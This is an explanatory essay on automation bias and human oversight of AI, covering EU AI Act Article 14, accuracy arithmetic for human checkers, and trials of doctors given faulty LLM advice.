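Law can look like the field where people rely on AI most carelessly just because its errors are better documented. Opposing lawyers point out mistakes and judges publish rulings about them, but neither happens when someone buys a useless supplement or overpays their taxes on a chatbot's advice.

Incident databases have the same bias, because people can only report failures they notice. The best-known mistakes are also the easiest to count twice, because several outlets may cover the same one. The AI Incident Database entry on *Fletcher*, for instance, links to coverage by Reuters and several legal websites.

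Incident reports cover only wrong answers that people accepted and someone later noticed. People don't report it when ChatGPT explains their blood test correctly. Polls include people who accepted correct answers, but don't record which answers were correct. Most of the Americans who acted on an unchecked answer in that week in May probably acted on a correct one.

Chatbot companies' logs contain both good and bad answers, and researchers could grade a random sample of those answers. But the logs don't show what users do after they stop typing. Someone who asks about chest pain and then stops replying may have gone to the hospital, gone to bed or opened a different chatbot.

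## Safeguards that depend on people relying on AI appropriately

Chatbot companies tell users to check important information. Courts hold lawyers responsible for every case they cite, even if an AI wrote the brief. Anthropic requires professional review of AI-assisted medical decisions. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as the safeguard American policymakers are quickly settling on for AI in government.

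These safeguards work only if someone accepts AI's good answers and rejects its bad ones. A notice on a chatbot leaves this to the user, who often asked because they didn't know the answer. Professional review leaves it to someone with training, and a legal duty of oversight requires organizations to arrange that review. Even a trained reviewer can make the results worse, depending on how good the AI is.

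### A law that mentions automation bias

The best-known legal duty of this kind is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Article 14 doesn't apply when a tenant asks a chatbot about a lease.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The company must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

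Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They see a considerable risk that companies will treat the article that mentions it as a duty to display a notice. They think the article should require measures that make over-reliance less likely.

They also point out that the duty falls on the company that provides the system, while the organization that uses it controls many causes of automation bias. For example, the bank, not the software company, decides how many loan applications an employee must review in an hour. Another article requires the bank to choose competent overseers, but only the provider has a duty to make them aware of automation bias.

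Enforcement would be hard too. Accepting one AI error doesn't prove that an overseer is biased, so a regulator would need a record of many decisions and some way to know which were right. When a job applicant is rejected, nobody may ever find out whether the decision was right.

Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite problem, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider could try to comply by encouraging overseers to doubt the system. If the overseers then overruled it too often, some people would be denied loans or jobs that the system had correctly recommended for them.

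None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Under the original law, all the rules would have applied by August 2027.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such changes. According to the regulation, the dates were delayed because technical standards were late and some countries were slow to set up the necessary authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, argues that the delay only gives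 the EU more time.

### When a checker makes the results worse

Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A person checks every answer, corrects a share h of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns a share f of its correct answers. The accuracy of the final answers is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than a only if the checker corrects more answers than they spoil:

(1 − a)h > a × f

Take a checker who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 10% of correct answers. With 1,000 answers, the results are:

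| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 300 | 30 |
| Errors corrected | 120 | 12 |
| Correct answers overturned | 70 | 97 |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 88.5% |

The same checker, working equally well, raises the weaker AI's accuracy by five percentage points and lowers the stronger one's by 8.5 points. Checking does more harm than good when the AI's accuracy is above h / (h + f), where h is the share of the AI's errors that the checker corrects and f is the share of its correct answers that the checker overturns. For this checker, that threshold is 80%. If an AI is right 97% of the time, a checker who corrects 40% of its errors would improve it only by overturning fewer than about 1.2% of its correct answers. Even a checker who corrected every error would do more harm than good by overturning more than 3.1% of the correct answers.

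This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If leaving an AI error in place does more than about eight times as much harm as changing a correct answer to a wrong one, the checker is worth having even in the right-hand column. That could easily be true if the AI's errors are missed heart attacks and the checker's are unnecessary appointments.

It also assumes that h and f stay the same as the AI improves, which they probably don't. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, and someone who rarely sees an error may stop looking for them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. But a checker who defers more will also overturn fewer correct answers. If they approve everything, both rates fall to zero and the final accuracy is the AI's own 97%, so the organization is paying for a check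 that has no effect.

### Doctors given faulty advice

Qazi and colleagues tested how well doctors handle bad advice from AI in a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

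Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the faulty advice affected only the three cases it concerned, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Doctors didn't have to look at the advice, and about 30% didn't, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss may have been larger among those who looked.

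The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better with no advice. An AI that is badly wrong in half its cases is much worse than the products doctors use, but the high error rate should have given the doctors more chances to become suspicious.

Earlier experiments with image software found similar problems. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them an image-based explanation of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this loss.

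*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

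Expertise clearly helped. But at those rates, the very experienced radiologists would improve on an AI only if it was right less than about 72% of the time, and the inexperienced ones only if it was right less than about half the time. The radiologists may have trusted the suggestions more than they would trust a real product's, because the researchers had made sure the first ones were all correct.

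### Better than before, but worse than the AI

A newer experiment shows both kinds of mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from an LLM called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

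That is a large improvement, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without it. However, the counts in the paper imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. If the physicians had copied every answer, they would have scored about five percentage points higher.

The physicians ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was wrong and rejected its answer in 10% of the cases where it was right. These rates are close to those of the invented checker above, and by the formula they mean the physicians could improve only an AI that was right less than about 76% of the time. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak model. In a separate test of CORA on similar questions, GPT-5 was right 93% of the time.

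Other studies also find that doctors benefit from AI without matching it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a randomized trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians in this trial seem to have made too little use of good advice, while those in Pakistan accepted too much bad advice.

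Two later trials had better results, but in neither did doctors working with AI clearly beat the AI working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which GPT-4 helped physicians make better decisions about patient care, though they took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial, doctors did better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they saw the opinion before or after forming their own.

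This pattern also appears outside medicine. For their 2024 paper *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, as the formula predicts. Those experiments mostly tested systems older than today's chatbots, but Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies reached a similar conclusion. The magazine also reports that highly trained experts, including physicians, are the most likely to overrule algorithms.

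These studies give reason to doubt that adding a doctor's approval to an AI's diagnosis will make the diagnosis more accurate, but they don't show that hospitals should remove doctors. In most of the studies, the AI received a written case that already contained the important facts. With a real patient, someone has to do the examination and notice what is missing. In the British trial, LLMs that did well on written cases did much worse when members of the public had to describe the symptoms.

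### Why more trust or less trust won't fix this

A general change in trust affects how people treat both good and bad advice. Making people more suspicious of AI so that they accept fewer errors can also lead them to reject more good advice, while reassuring them can lead them to accept more errors.

Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When physicians had answered wrongly and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they saw support in the sources and 34% if they didn't. When physicians had answered correctly and CORA was wrong, they gave up their own answer 65% of the time if they saw support and 8% if they didn't.

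Convincing-looking sources therefore made physicians more likely to accept good advice and much more likely to accept bad advice. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad advice shrank from 26 percentage points to 12. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the figures for bad advice come from only 48 decisions, and questions with convincing sources may have differed in other ways.

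The same problem arises for the checker who reviews an AI that is right 97% of the time. Suppose this person normally corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns 10% of its correct answers, which gives a final accuracy of 88.5%. If a warning raises those rates to 50% and 20%, accuracy falls to 79.1%. If reassurance lowers them to 20% and 5%, accuracy rises to 92.8%, but 24 of the AI's 30 errors in every 1,000 cases get through, compared with 18 without reassurance or a warning.

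By the same logic, the best policy for this checker would be to approve everything, which is no safeguard. The checker can catch more errors without rejecting more good answers only by getting better at telling them apart. That takes information about the particular answer, such as a source that contradicts it, or knowledge the checker didn't have before.

Changing people's stated trust may not change their behavior much. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 between how much people said they trusted an AI and how often they agreed with it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and concluded that when reported trust falls, reliance doesn't consistently fall with it. But only one of the six exposed people to AI errors in a controlled way,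 so the conclusion rests on little evidence.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Green (2021) looked at 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that such policies can do harm. Green cites evidence that people are bad at this kind of oversight. If so, requiring it won't prevent the algorithms' mistakes, but it can still reassure the public and make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty or controversial system. When an algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

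Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

One reply is that people who oversee AI do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several other roles in *Humans in the Loop*. A person can keep a service running when the software fails, give reasons for a decision, take responsibility for it, and treat the people affected with dignity. A family that loses its benefits may want to explain its situation to someone who can answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

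These are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't show that the system is safe. They also hold only if the person has real power. *From model failure to system harm* cites research arguing that a clinician's presence isn't enough unless the clinician has the knowledge, time and authority to step in. An employee who must approve 300 decisions a day can't explain any of them well, and it would be unfair to hold that employee responsible for the errors.

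Another reply is that human review can be useful for appeals, even when the same reviewer would make routine decisions worse. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 970 right. If half of the 30 people with wrong decisions appeal, along with 2% of those with correct ones, there will be 15 justified appeals and about 19 unjustified ones. A reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and overturns 10% of correct decisions would fix six decisions and make about two correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 97% to about 97.4%. If the same reviewer checked all 1,000 decisions, accuracy would fall to 88.5%.

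Appeals work better here because the people affected help select which decisions get reviewed, and they know things about their own lives that the AI may have gotten wrong. But they can appeal only if they find out about the decision and know how to challenge it, and they won't appeal an error in their favor, such as a wrongly approved loan.

Review can also be worthwhile for rare, severe errors, since preventing one disaster may justify many unnecessary interventions. But Green's objection still applies. Rare errors are easy to miss, so an agency making this argument should have to show that its reviewers catch these errors.

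### Comparing the remedies

Published error rates for each field could help people decide whether to ask a chatbot. Someone who knew that chatbots usually get recent immigration rules wrong might call a legal aid group instead. Regular public tests such as Full Fact's are a start. No trial seems to have shown that such figures change what people do, and an average error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong.

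Independent testing doesn't depend on users in the same way, because once a tester finds a fault, the company can fix it for everyone. Researchers at Mount Sinai found that normal blood test results could stop ChatGPT Health from showing its suicide crisis banner, a fault few users would have noticed. The evidence that testing finds faults is strong, but results depend heavily on the questions and the format, as the replication of the same team's emergency test showed.

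Organizations could test their human checkers too. A hospital could mix known errors into a sample of AI reports, then count how many its doctors catch and how many correct reports they change. The results would give the hospital measured values for h and f, and the kind of evidence Green wants from government agencies. Laux and Ruschemeier also want the technical standards for the AI Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias.

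A system could also decline to answer when it is unsure. This makes sense because in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could. Suppose an AI would get 80 of 100 questions right but declines 20, including half of those it would get wrong. It would then be right on 70 of the 80 it answers, or 87.5%. The user would lose ten right answers but would have ten fewer wrong ones to spot.

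Some evidence from medicine supports this approach. *From model failure to system harm* cites a method that reduces automation bias by withholding some of an AI's recommendations. But declining to answer helps only if the user has a better source to turn to, and people may prefer a product that always answers. The chatbots in NewsGuard's tests had stopped declining by August 2025.

Other checks work regardless of how much the user trusts AI. For example, software can search a database for every case cited in a legal brief and flag any it can't find. If the database is complete, this should catch nearly all invented cases, but not real cases cited for the wrong point.

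Article 14 has a stricter rule for AI that identifies people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would independently reject 40% of false matches and 10% of true ones, adding the second person reduces the share of false matches that get through from 60% to 36%, but raises the share of true matches rejected from 10% to 19%. That may be worthwhile when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest, but EU or national law can waive the rule for police and border control. The benefit will be smaller if both people tend to be misled by the same resemblances.

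Some designers make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, but the evidence on this is mixed. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues later asked 298 people to predict which university students would drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. People who had to answer first accepted more of the wrong advice. Final accuracy was 73%, no better than the AI's own. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may not hold for other kinds of errors.

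Some research supports training people to use AI, but its effect on catching errors is unclear. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that doctors may benefit more from LLMs if they are also trained in AI. Yet the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and did much worse when some of the advice was wrong. They might have done even worse without the training, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. The EU has relaxed its training rule. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding.
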